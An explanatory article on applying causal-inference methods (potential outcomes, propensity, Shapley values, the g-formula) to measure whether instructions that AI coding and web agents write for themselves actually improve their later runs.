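# Measuring the Causal Effect of Instructions an AI Agent Writes for Itself

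## What are self-written instructions, and how do they change an agent's own data?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions. The program gives the model the task and a view of the current situation, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or clicking a link, and the program executes the action and reports the result. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a step limit. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. Each run normally starts with the same weights and a fresh context, so the agent can repeat a mistake it made in an earlier run.

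Developers have tried to fix this by having agents write instructions for themselves. After a run, a model reviews what happened and writes a lesson, called a rule here. The program saves the rule and includes it in the text the model reads at the start of later runs. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call systems that improve in this way, while the model's parameters stay fixed, self-evolving agents. Rules are a form of what the paper calls condensed experience, meaning summaries and heuristics that the system distils from recordings of past runs. The paper calls the recordings themselves raw experience.

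Comparing an agent's recorded runs with and without a rule doesn't reliably show whether the rule helps, because the agent wrote the rule based on those records and the rule then affects what later runs add to them.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in a software project by editing the code and submitting a patch, which a grader checks with its own tests. Several times, the agent fixes the reported bug but breaks an unrelated module and submits anyway, so the submissions fail. The agent then writes itself the rule "run the full test suite before submitting".

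That rule came from a stream, a sequence of runs over which the agent keeps and updates one store of rules. Each run ends in an outcome, here pass or fail, but often no real grader is available to supply it. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the model that did the task read the run back and label it a success or a failure, without access to the right answer. The outcome in the agent's records can therefore differ from the true one.

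The writer, usually another model call, then uses the finished run and its outcome to produce one or more rules. The program adds them to the store, which may be a single text file or a database. When a new task arrives, retrieval picks which stored rules the agent will see. Some systems load every rule, while others search for rules that came from similar tasks. A run has exposure to the test-suite rule if the rule is in the text that the agent reads during that run.

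An agent may not follow an instruction it has read. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that in memory methods generally, the stored text is only an input to a model that still decides every step. The agent can read the rule and submit without running any tests. (A developer who wants to force the tests to run can use a hook, a command that the surrounding program executes whatever the model decides.) Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, therefore separates what an agent can see from what it loads, what it follows and how the task turns out. Zhang also notes that text in the prompt can change behavior even when the agent never invokes the procedure the text describes.

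### Forms that rules take

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of the loop that runs over a single task. It uses an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that explains in words what went wrong. If an attempt fails, the reflection goes into memory and the actor tries the same task again, until the evaluator accepts the result or the attempts run out. The memory usually holds only the last one to three reflections. The self-reflection model reads that memory as well as the new attempt, so even within a single task, earlier reflections influence later ones.

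In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an agent carries rules from one task to the next and writes them only from successful runs. In the version that learns during use, a model judges each finished run. If it judges the run successful, the writer extracts a workflow, a reusable sequence of steps in which placeholders replace specifics such as the product name "dry cat food". Our coding agent could not have learned its rule under this design, because the rule came from failed submissions. Workflows also build on each other. On a map website, the agent first wrote a workflow for finding a place by its name. It later followed that workflow at the start of a longer task, and from that run wrote another for getting the place's zip code.

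ReasoningBank learns from both successful and failed runs. After a success, the writer is told to explain why the run worked, and after a failure, to reflect on the cause and state a lesson for preventing it. It may produce up to three items per run, each with a title, a one-line description and a few sentences of content. In Ouyang and colleagues' default setup, the agent's system prompt for a new task includes the items from the single most similar past task, along with a request to discuss at each step whether to use them. The system adds new items to the pool without removing any.

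Commercial coding agents keep their rules in instruction files. More than 60,000 open-source projects use an open format called AGENTS.md, a plain text file in the project's main folder. Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the file can specify which commands an agent should run and what must be true before a change is complete. The format's sample file includes an instruction to always run the tests before committing code, which is very close to our rule. People can write the file themselves or have a coding agent draft it.

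Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code separates instructions that people write, stored in files named CLAUDE.md, from notes that the model writes for itself, called "auto memory". An index of those notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads at the start of every conversation, and the model opens the more detailed files when it needs them. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Memories*, its coding agent Codex has a similar feature that generates memory files in the background from earlier conversations.

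A CLAUDE.md file is not self-written, but it can create the same feedback loop as self-written instructions. Anthropic advises people to add to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. When a person follows that advice, Claude's mistakes lead to new rules, and those rules affect its later outcomes.

### Why anyone needs the answer

Users act on their beliefs about whether a rule works. Claude Code's notes are plain text that a user can edit or delete at any time. A developer who decides that the test-suite rule does nothing will delete it, and one who trusts it may start to review the agent's patches less closely. Ouyang and colleagues mention forgetting as a possible extension of their system, and a program that deletes rules automatically also needs some way to score them. Keeping every rule has drawbacks too. The full test suite takes time in every run where the agent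 follows the rule, and Anthropic warns that longer instruction files make Claude follow them less consistently.

The popularity of an instruction format is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the AGENTS.md format, concedes in a post that "adoption isn't evidence", because a format can spread for its convenience whether or not it changes what agents do on real tasks.

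### What it means for a rule to help

For a given run, let $Z = 1$ if the agent sees the rule and $Z = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $Y$ be the outcome, with $Y = 1$ if the patch passes the grader and $Y = 0$ if it fails. Let $D$ be the difficulty of the task and $M$ the contents of the store when the run began.

Every run has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, what would happen if the agent saw the test-suite rule, and $Y(0)$, what would happen if it didn't. The effect of the rule on that run is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the effect on a single run. Researchers usually estimate the average effect over many runs instead, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$.

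If an agent fails a task without the rule, writes the rule, then retries with it and passes, each attempt still shows only one of its two potential outcomes. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a headache that persists before an aspirin and is gone after it. The person before and the person after are separate units with two potential outcomes each, and two of those four are missing. The headache might have passed without the aspirin. Likewise, the agent's second attempt might have passed without the rule, because a language model samples its output at random and can succeed on a retry with no new advice. Researchers can, however, estimate the average of each potential outcome for that task by running the agent repeatedly from the same starting point, with the rule in some runs and without it in others.

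Confounding is a difference between the compared groups that affects the outcome and that the rule did not cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, the test-suite rule raises the pass rate by five points, from 80% to 85% on easy tasks and from 40% to 45% on hard ones. Retrieval shows the rule mostly on tasks that resemble past failures, which tend to be hard, so 80 of the hard tasks get the rule but only 20 of the easy ones do.

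| | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule shown | 17 of 20 | 36 of 80 | 53 of 100 |
| Rule absent | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |

A plain comparison makes a helpful rule appear to lower the pass rate by 19 points. Difficulty is the confounder, since it affects both whether the agent sees the rule and whether the patch passes. Zhang raises the same objection to comparing runs in which an agent retrieved a skill with runs in which it didn't, because the agent itself selected the two groups.

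Randomizing which runs show the rule removes the problem. If the program flips a fair coin before each of the 200 runs and shows the rule on heads, each group will contain about half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. The expected pass rates are then 65% with the rule and 60% without it, and the difference is the true effect of five percentage points. Randomization also balances all other features of the tasks on average, including those nobody recorded.

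When an agent's rules aren't shown at random, a very good retrieval step can make its records more misleading about their effects. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates a treatment that lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average. When a "perfect doctor" gives it only to patients it won't harm, treated patients do better than untreated ones by 2.17. When a clueless doctor flips a coin to decide, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. Retrieval that shows the test-suite rule exactly where it helps selects cases the way the perfect doctor selects patients. It may well be the right way to run the agent, but its records can't be analyzed as if the rule had been shown at random.

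The propensity is the probability that the agent sees the rule in a given run, given what was known beforehand, written as $e(D, M) = P(Z = 1 \mid D, M)$. *Relaxed covariate overlap and margin-based causal effect estimation* (2018) credits the central result about it to the statisticians Rosenbaum and Rubin. If treatment is as good as random among units with the same confounders, it is also as good as random among units with the same propensity. In the table above, the propensity is 0.2 for easy tasks and 0.8 for hard ones, and comparing runs within each column gives the correct effect of five points. This comparison requires a record of each task's difficulty, which an ordinary log is unlikely to include.

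Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that the propensity lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of run. If retrieval always showed the rule on hard tasks, every hard run would include it, and any estimate for hard tasks would have to extrapolate from easy ones. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) gives this extrapolation as a main reason to check for overlap. Self-written rules easily violate the condition. No run can contain the test-suite rule before the agent writes it, and if the program then loads it at the start of every session, every later run does. The runs without the rule are then all early ones, when the store was also smaller. A coin flip restores overlap by design, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes.

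### Where a rule gets into later data

Writing $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for a run assumes that its outcome depends only on whether that run had the rule. Statisticians call this no interference. The assumption fails for flu shots, because a friend's vaccination lowers your own risk. It also fails for an agent that keeps learning, because what the agent saw in run 5 can change the store it reads in run 6.

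The first change is in the agent's actions. An agent that follows the test-suite rule spends steps and time on tests, finds and repairs some broken modules, and may have fewer steps left for the bug it was asked to fix.

When the rule changes the agent's actions, it also changes the evidence they leave. The record of the run now contains test output that would otherwise not exist, and it shows a bug that the agent caught and fixed where there might have been a failed submission. If the rule works well, the failures that prompted it stop appearing in the log. Someone who reads only the recent runs could reasonably conclude that the agent never breaks unrelated modules and that the rule is a waste of time.

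The writer works from that evidence, so the rule also affects which rules come next. In Agent Workflow Memory, if the rule makes a run pass instead of fail, the run adds a workflow that would not otherwise have been added. In ReasoningBank, the same change has the writer explain a success instead of diagnosing a failure. In symbols, $M_{t+1}$ depends on $M_t$, on the actions in run $t$ and on the recorded outcome of run $t$, all of which the rule can influence. Chance also affects which rules the writer produces. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, explain that the writer's input depends on earlier outcomes and its output on random sampling, so small early differences can compound into very different stores. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, is particularly concerned that when a sound decision fails through bad luck, the writer will turn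 that one outcome into a lasting rule against the decision.

In deployment, the rule can also change which tasks the agent gets, whereas a benchmark's task list is fixed. A developer whose agent has stopped breaking things may give it larger jobs, and one who is tired of waiting for the test suite may go back to making small fixes by hand. In both cases the difficulty $D$ of later tasks is partly an effect of the rule, so a falling pass rate could be a sign that the rule worked.

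How much of this happens depends on which parts of the loop are running. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for whether new conversations can add to the memory files and whether future sessions use existing memories. With writing off and reading on, the memory files stay fixed, and the test-suite rule can affect a run only by being in the agent's context during that run. With both on, a rule the agent saw in run 5 can still affect run 50 through other rules it led the agent to write, even if those rules don't mention tests.

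## Which effect of a rule do we want to measure?

A developer who asks whether the test-suite rule works could be asking whether the agent does better in the runs where it reads the rule, whether the rule is worth keeping in the store, whether the agent would have learned something better without it, or whether the agent should be writing rules at all. Answering each question means comparing a different pair of situations, so each has its own estimand, the exact quantity we want to estimate. These estimands can differ in size and sign for the same rule.

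### The exposure effect: showing the rule in one run

The exposure effect is the usual average effect, $\tau_{\text{show}} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, with everything but the rule held fixed. Holding everything else fixed is hard because removing a rule also shortens the prompt, which may help by itself. In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) either deleted pieces of an instruction file or replaced them with neutral filler of the same length. The filler comparison estimates what the content contributes, and the deletion comparison gives the net effect, including any benefit of a shorter prompt. If a rule's content helps but its length hurts, it makes sense to shorten the rule rather than delete it.

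The average effect also depends on which runs it includes. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a lesson after each run and compared its scores with and without that lesson in the prompt. Many lessons helped on tasks where the same pattern applied but hurt on tasks that only looked similar, a difference that a single average over all tasks would hide. Broad, vaguely worded lessons did more harm than specific ones.

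A developer deciding when to show a rule therefore needs the exposure effect for each kind of task. Suppose the test-suite rule raises the pass rate by 10 points in the 5% of runs where retrieval now shows it, but would lower it by 3 points in the other 95%, where the changes are trivial and the tests slow. Showing the rule in every run would lower the overall pass rate by 2.35 points compared with never showing it (0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.35).

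### The store effect: keeping the rule available

Let $M^{+r}$ be a snapshot of the store that contains rule $r$, and $M^{-r}$ the same snapshot without it. The store effect is the difference between them over all runs, including those in which the agent never sees the rule:

$$\tau_{\text{store}} = E[Y(M^{+r}) - Y(M^{-r})] = E[e(D,M)\,\tau_{\text{show}}(D,M)]$$

Here $e(D,M)$ is the rule's propensity once it is in the store, and $\tau_{\text{show}}(D,M)$ is the exposure effect for runs of that kind. The second equality holds if a stored rule can affect a run only when the agent sees it. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this equality for stored memories in general. A rule that adds 10 points in the 5% of runs where retrieval picks it has a store effect of 0.5 points.

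The store effect is the right measure for deciding whether to delete a rule from a store that is no longer changing. If it's near zero, the developer should check how often the agent saw the rule. The rule may be useless, in which case it can be deleted, or it may be a good rule that retrieval never finds, in which case the developer should fix retrieval.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) contains a direct test of this kind. Agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned goal and kept notes on what they learned. The researchers then picked three agents, erased every mention of one technique or belief from each agent's notes, and compared the edited and intact versions over five one-hour runs on each of four goals.

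One agent had learned that throwing a rock hard enough creates extra blocks. Without that knowledge, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals didn't change. Another had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers once the note was erased. The third had learned to throw blocks while jumping. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But it also got more objects up there, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. Whether that note was worth keeping depends on which goal the agent will face more often.

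### The stream effect: what the agent learns afterwards

If the agent is still writing, deleting a rule can change which rules it writes next. The stream effect compares two streams of $T$ runs that start from the same point, one in which the rule may enter the store and one in which the program blocks it:

$$\tau_{\text{stream}} = E\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Y_t^{\text{allowed}} - Y_t^{\text{blocked}}\right)\right]$$

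The agent writes its own later rules in each stream, so the comparison includes the effects of any later rules that the original rule causes or prevents. The program has to block the rule throughout. If a developer deletes it only once, the agent may write it again after the next failure, and the comparison then measures the effect of delaying the rule.

A stream effect can be negative because a rule stops the agent from trying things. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on text games that the agents had to figure out by playing. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed, and the agent's prompt gained a rule against many untried combinations, including one that would have succeeded. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a similar case in an agent that searches for better ways to prepare data. The agent correctly recorded that rebalancing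 the data had lowered performance once, but concluded that rebalancing was generally ineffective and didn't try it again.

In both cases the rule could look harmless in a frozen test. If an agent hasn't yet found a better method, it loses little by being told not to look for one. So a developer deciding whether to delete a rule from an agent that keeps learning needs the stream effect, even though measuring it requires far more resources.

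### The writing effect: rules against no rules

The writing effect concerns the whole procedure:

$$\tau_{\text{write}} = E\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Y_t^{\text{writing on}} - Y_t^{\text{writing off}}\right)\right]$$

This is the effect that matters when deciding whether to switch self-writing off, but its size depends on what the agent does instead. In the game experiments, Li, Qiu and colleagues compared Reflexion, which writes lessons after each attempt, with an agent that carried nothing from one attempt to the next and with an agent that reread the full records of its earlier attempts. With the model Kimi K3, the average scores were 40.4 for Reflexion, 31.9 for the agent with no memory and 48.0 for the agent with full records. Writing lessons therefore raised the score by 8.5 points compared with remembering nothing and lowered it by 7.6 points compared with keeping the records.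 The second comparison also depends on the model, since with Claude Opus 5, Reflexion and the agent with full records scored about the same, at 48.8 and 48.2.

### One rule, four answers

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs with an empty store, and it writes the test-suite rule at the start of a stream of 200 runs. Retrieval shows the rule in 5% of runs, where the rule raises the pass rate from 40% to 50%. If the program blocks the rule, the agent keeps breaking modules until, after run 50, it writes a better method, which is to run the relevant tests after every edit. That method adds 10 points in 20% of the remaining runs, or 1.5 points averaged over the whole stream. An agent that has the test-suite rule sees too few of these failures to come up with the better method. In both streams, the agent's other rules add another 1.5 points.

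| Effect | Pass rate with | Pass rate without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, in runs where retrieval picks the rule | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Store, with nothing else in it | 60.5% | 60% | +0.5 |
| Stream, rule allowed or blocked | 62% | 63% | −1 |
| Writing on or off | 62% | 60% | +2 |

Based on a frozen test, the developer would keep the rule, and keeping it would lower performance over the stream by one point. But the negative stream effect is no reason to turn writing off, because the agent gains two points from writing even with this rule in its store.

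### When rules depend on each other

The value of a rule often depends on which other rules are present. Let $V(S)$ be the pass rate when the agent has the set of rules $S$, and let $N$ be the full set of $n$ rules. Leave-one-out removes rule $i$ from the full set and measures the drop in pass rate, $V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$. Leave-one-in adds rule $i$ to an empty set and measures the gain, $V(\{i\}) - V(\varnothing)$.

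The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over everything in between. Imagine adding the rules one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the pass rate changes when rule $i$ arrives. The average of those changes is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\Big(V(B_o + i) - V(B_o)\Big)$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $o$. The set $B_o$ contains the rules that come before rule $i$ in order $o$, and $B_o + i$ is that set with rule $i$ added.

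With two rules there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-in and leave-one-out results.

Suppose rule A is "run the full test suite before submitting". If rule B is "never submit until all tests pass", the two are near-duplicates and either one is enough on its own. If B is instead "start the test database before running tests", and the tests can't run without the database, neither rule helps on its own.

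| | A and B are duplicates | A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with neither | 60% | 60% |
| Pass rate with A only | 65% | 60% |
| Pass rate with B only | 65% | 60% |
| Pass rate with both | 65% | 65% |
| Leave-one-in, each rule | +5 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, each rule | 0 | +5 |
| Shapley value, each rule | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Leave-one-out makes both duplicates look worthless, so a developer who trusts it may delete both and lose five points. Self-written stores are prone to this problem because a system like ReasoningBank, which never removes items, can easily collect several versions of one lesson. Erasing every mention of a technique, as Cloos and colleagues did, avoids the problem because it treats all the copies as one rule.

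The Shapley values add up to the total gain of five points in both columns, so they are a sensible way to divide credit. But they are a poor guide to deletion. Each rule scores 2.5 in both columns, even though deleting one of two duplicates leaves the gain unchanged and deleting one of two rules that only work together removes all five points. Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of deleting a single rule, as long as the developer measures again before deleting another.

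Leave-one-out can also identify a harmful rule. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), one of a shopping agent's stored workflows was to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". Removing that workflow raised the number of successes and the average reward in each of two comparisons, though each condition had only one run of 50 attempts.

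### Shapley values for instruction files

Two 2026 papers apply Shapley values to skills, which are instruction files that describe how to do a kind of task. Both divide a file into pieces and measure what each piece contributes, so their results concern the effect of exposure to fixed text.

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested every subset of the instruction blocks in three skills. The skills had 9, 10 and 11 blocks, which gave 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. Leave-one-in and leave-one-out gave many blocks tied scores, while the Shapley values separated them. Ties are to be expected, because each version was run on only three test cases and its success rate could take only four values. Removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values also lowered success faster than removing the top blocks in the other rankings. But Liu and colleagues scored each removal by averaging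 over all subsets that lacked the removed blocks. The Shapley value is also an average over subsets, so this test favors it.

The more useful finding is that valuable blocks tended to connect a condition to an action. In a scheduling skill, code for deciding when to try a different machine contributed 0.116 to a success rate that runs from 0 to 1. A sentence in another skill that explained why a problem occurs in Word files, without telling the agent what to do, scored −0.019.

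Running every subset quickly becomes impossible, because 30 rules have more than a billion subsets. Li, Liu and colleagues instead sampled orders in which to add the pieces, excluding any order that would leave an instruction pointing to a missing script. They valued the pieces of four skills written by automatic optimizers, with up to 49 pieces each. On artificial skills whose pieces had known values, their method recovered those values, whereas leave-one-out gave duplicate pieces a value of zero and counted the joint gain of complementary pieces twice. In a real spreadsheet skill, they likewise found that removing either of two redundant pieces barely changed performance, while removing both clearly lowered it.

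Their estimated values also added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured gain from each skill's content. This is weak evidence that the credit went to the right pieces, because the changes along any one order must sum to the difference between the full file and the starting point. A better test is whether the values identify text that can be removed. When Li, Liu and colleagues removed pieces from the lowest value upward and tested on separate tasks, their ranking preserved performance better than leave-one-out, though the margin was small (0.026 in the area under the performance curve).

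An editor then rewrote the skills using the estimated values. The new versions averaged 69% of the original length and scored 1.3 points lower. The paper calls this compression lossless, but on the mathematics benchmark the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8, so a large loss is still possible there.

### Leaving parts out of the writing process

In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the terms leave-one-in and leave-one-out for a different comparison. They divided the instructions around a small language model into four slots: the agent's role, its strategy, its output format, and control rules for catching its own mistakes. All four began empty. An optimizer then used feedback from trial runs to write text for one slot, for all but one, or for all four. Their leave-one-in result is therefore a writing effect for one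 slot, not the effect of removing a finished instruction.

On 134 simulated household tasks, the model succeeded 64.2% of the time with no added instructions. Writing only control rules raised this to 76.1%. The separate gains for role, strategy and format were 3.0, 0.7 and 0.7 points, none of them statistically significant. Writing all four slots together gained 1.5 points, far less than the 16.4 that Nguyen and colleagues get by adding the separate gains.

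The budget caused that gap, so it isn't evidence that the four kinds of instruction duplicate each other. The optimizer had 64 trial runs for the whole set, or 16 per slot, which was too few for it to accept and keep a single change. Every slot stayed empty, so the supposedly full set of instructions was identical to having none, and its 1.5-point gain was noise.

The same problem affects the single-slot results. Each slot was given 32 trial runs, and only the control slot ended up with any text. The 3.0 points for the role slot therefore also came from comparing identical prompts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a good role instruction would have helped. The size of the control slot's effect is also uncertain. When the optimizer used all 64 trial runs on control rules, the success rate was 72.4%, lower than with 32 runs, and the gain over no instructions was no longer statistically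 significant (p = 0.07).

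## Why do an agent's ordinary logs give a wrong answer?

An ordinary log lists the task, the rules the agent saw and the recorded outcome of each run. Scoring a rule the obvious way, by subtracting the pass rate of runs without it from the pass rate of runs with it, can give a wrong answer for several reasons, and collecting more runs doesn't fix most of them.

### Retrieval picks the hard tasks

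Return to the example in which half the tasks are hard, retrieval shows the test-suite rule in 80% of hard runs and 20% of easy ones, and the rule adds 5 points to each kind. If the agent passes 90% of the easy tasks without the rule, instead of 80%, and still 40% of the hard ones, the log gives these pass rates:

- with the rule, 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 45 = 55%
- without the rule, 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%

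The rule now appears to cost 25 points. To see where they come from, split the logged difference in two:

$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid Z=1] + \big(E[Y(0) \mid Z=1] - E[Y(0) \mid Z=0]\big)$$

The first term is the rule's effect in the runs that had it, which is +5 percentage points. The term in brackets is the gap that would exist between the two groups even if no run had the rule, which is 50% against 80%, or −30 points. The two terms add up to −25. Because retrieval creates the gap, collecting more runs would only make the estimate of −25 more precise.

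*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) used a simulation to test a score that many developers might try first, which rates each memory by how often the agent succeeded in runs that retrieved it. When retrieval was random, ranking memories by score closely matched ranking them by true usefulness, with a correlation of 0.89. Simsek then added 30 specialist memories that were very useful but were retrieved only on hard tasks. The correlation fell to −0.33, so more useful memories tended to rank lower. Looking only at hard tasks raised it to just 0.14.

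Difficulty can also make bad memories look more harmful than they are. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied logs of a Reflexion agent, running on the old model GPT-3.5-turbo, in simulated household tasks. On 16 tasks the agent kept writing near-copies of the same reflection, and none of its 121 reflections on those tasks named the right object. Across all 50 tasks that needed a reflection, those with more repetition tended to take more attempts to solve (a correlation of 0.81). But bad reflections can't be the whole reason the 16 tasks were difficult. When Dixit and colleagues reran them with the memory wiped before each attempt, the agent solved only two, both on the first try, and did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The correlation also arises partly because a task that takes more attempts produces more reflections that can repeat.

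Comparing only runs of equal difficulty avoids this bias, but the measure of difficulty has to come from before the run. The number of steps the agent took is unsuitable because the test-suite rule itself adds steps. Comparing runs of equal length would match harder tasks without the rule to easier tasks with it.

### The agent writes rules after failures

Comparing the same agent before and after it wrote a rule avoids the bias from retrieval selecting which tasks get the rule, but introduces a different bias. Suppose an agent has a 65% chance of passing each run, whatever rules it has written. A program reviews its runs in batches of five and has it write a rule whenever three or more fail. This happens by chance in 24% of batches, and the average pass rate in those batches is 35%. The expected pass rate in the next batch is still 65%, so the log shows an average gain of 30 percentage points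 even though the rule has no effect.

This is regression to the mean. Unusually bad results improve on average when measured again, because some of them were bad luck. Retrying a single failed task is the extreme case. With the mix of easy and hard tasks above, six out of seven failures are on hard tasks. Even with no rule, the pass rate in the log rises from 0% on the failed attempts to 47% on the retries.

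*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) shows how much of this movement is chance in real coding agents. It compared agents with and without several memory systems. Depending on the system, runs with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that a run without memory had failed, and failed 15 to 21 that the run without memory had solved. Two runs without memory each solved about 18 tasks that the other failed. In 71 runs, the agent with memory succeeded where all four runs without it had failed, but only 6 of those 71 contained any sign that the agent had made good use of a memory.

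### A reported recurrence rate of zero

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team at Microsoft that kept an instruction file for its coding agents and added a rule whenever someone found a mistake that seemed likely to recur. One rule prohibited the agent from disposing of a network client that another component manages. Most of the 18 main rules came from human reviewers, review bots or production errors, and four came from what the paper calls proactive analysis. The paper tracks nine kinds of error and reports that none recurred in 74 "session-exposures" after the team added the matching rules.

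There were only 11 sessions. Each error's exposure count is the number of sessions left after its rule was added, so a rule added in the third session has eight exposures whether or not the agent had any occasion to repeat the mistake. Four sessions were for generating code, and the other seven were reviews, incident investigations, architecture work and maintenance, which probably gave the agent fewer chances to repeat the errors. If only the code-generation sessions count, there were at most 36 opportunities.

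How strongly zero recurrences supports the rules depends on how often the errors would have occurred without them, and Aggarwal and Ghalaty give no such rates. The estimates here treat the 74 exposures as independent, which is generous because all nine errors share the same sessions. If each error would normally occur in 5% of sessions, nine useless rules would produce zero recurrences only 2% of the time with 74 exposures, and 16% of the time with 36 opportunities. If each error would normally occur in 1% of sessions, useless rules would produce zero recurrences 48% of the time, even with all 74.

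Rates as low as 1% are plausible because the team tracked errors that had already happened. If there are 200 possible mistakes, each with a 1% chance of appearing in a session, about ten will appear in the first five sessions, and each will get a rule. Most of those ten would not have come back soon even without a rule.

The paper also reports that reviewers moved on from small mistakes to questions of design. Only 14% of the review comments it analyzed concerned mechanical correctness or style, but it has no matching figure from before the rules, only the reviewers' impressions. Aggarwal and Ghalaty call the result observational, not causal proof, and propose running agents with and without the rules on the same queue of tasks, which would settle the question. The study shows that a team can maintain such a file and that its errors didn't obviously persist, but it doesn't show that the rules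 stopped them.

### Earlier outcomes decide which rules the agent sees now

Recording more data and adjusting for it may not fix these problems, because over a stream of runs the history that needs adjusting for is partly an effect of the rule.

Medical researchers faced this problem when studying the HIV drug zidovudine. A patient's CD4 count, which measures immune cells, predicts both survival and whether the patient gets the drug, so it is a confounder. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that earlier doses of the drug also change the count. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding affected by past treatment.

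For an agent, take two runs on the same software project. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ indicate whether the agent sees the rule in each run, $L$ whether the first run passes, and $Y$ whether the second run passes. Let $U$ be something about the project that nobody recorded, such as how tangled the code is. An arrow means that one thing can affect another:

$$Z_1 \to L \to Z_2 \to Y, \qquad L \to Y, \qquad L \leftarrow U \to Y$$

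A failure in the first run makes retrieval more likely to show the rule in the second, so there is an arrow from $L$ to $Z_2$. A success leaves a useful workflow in the store, so there is also an arrow from $L$ to $Y$. We want to compare how the second run would go if the agent saw the rule in both runs with how it would go if the agent saw it in neither.

Ignoring $U$ for now, suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent sees the rule in the first run, and seeing it raises that run's pass rate from 50% to 70%. Without the rule, the second run passes 40% of the time after a failure and 80% after a success. Seeing the rule in the second run adds 5 percentage points to either rate. Retrieval shows the agent the rule in the second run 80% of the time after a failure and 20% after a success.

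| Method | Pass rate in second run, rule never shown | Pass rate in second run, rule always shown | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 60% | 73% | +13 |
| Log, ignoring the first outcome | 72% | 60% | −12 |
| Log, adjusting for the first outcome | 64% | 69% | +5 |

Ignoring the first run's outcome makes the rule look harmful, because the agent tends to see the rule in the second run after failing the first. Adjusting for that outcome, by comparing only streams in which the first run ended the same way, gives the correct sign but misses 8 of the 13 points of benefit. Those 8 points come from having passed the first run more often, and the comparison removes them by holding the first outcome fixed.

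Comparing streams with the same first outcome also introduces bias through $U$. Among projects where the first run passed, those that passed without the rule are likely to have cleaner code than those that passed with it. The comparison is therefore between cleaner projects and more tangled ones, even though the coin flip had made the groups alike. This is collider bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives both this bias and the blocked part of the effect as reasons ordinary adjustment fails here.

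The solution goes back to Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, and is called the g-formula. It has two steps:

1. Estimate the second run's pass rate for every combination of first exposure, first outcome and second exposure.
2. Average those pass rates over the first outcomes, weighting each outcome by how often it follows the first exposure we are asking about.

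$$E[Y(z_1,z_2)] = \sum_{l} P(L=l \mid Z_1=z_1)\; E[Y \mid Z_1=z_1, L=l, Z_2=z_2]$$

This gives the true values, 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60% for "never shown" and 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 85 = 73% for "always shown". Ordinary adjustment uses the same pass rates but weights the first outcomes identically in both calculations, as if the rule did not affect them. This mistake can hide an effect completely. In a table of hypothetical patients in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, ordinary adjustment gives a risk of 0.59 both for patients who are always treated and for those who are never treated. The g-formula gives 0.48 and 0.66 from the same table.

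The formula assumes sequential exchangeability, which means that among streams with the same recorded history, whether the agent sees the rule in the next run is unrelated to how the stream would go with or without it. The assumption allows tangled code to affect the outcomes, as long as it affects retrieval only through things in the record. The formula also needs the overlap condition to hold, so after every kind of history, the agent must sometimes see the rule and sometimes not see it.

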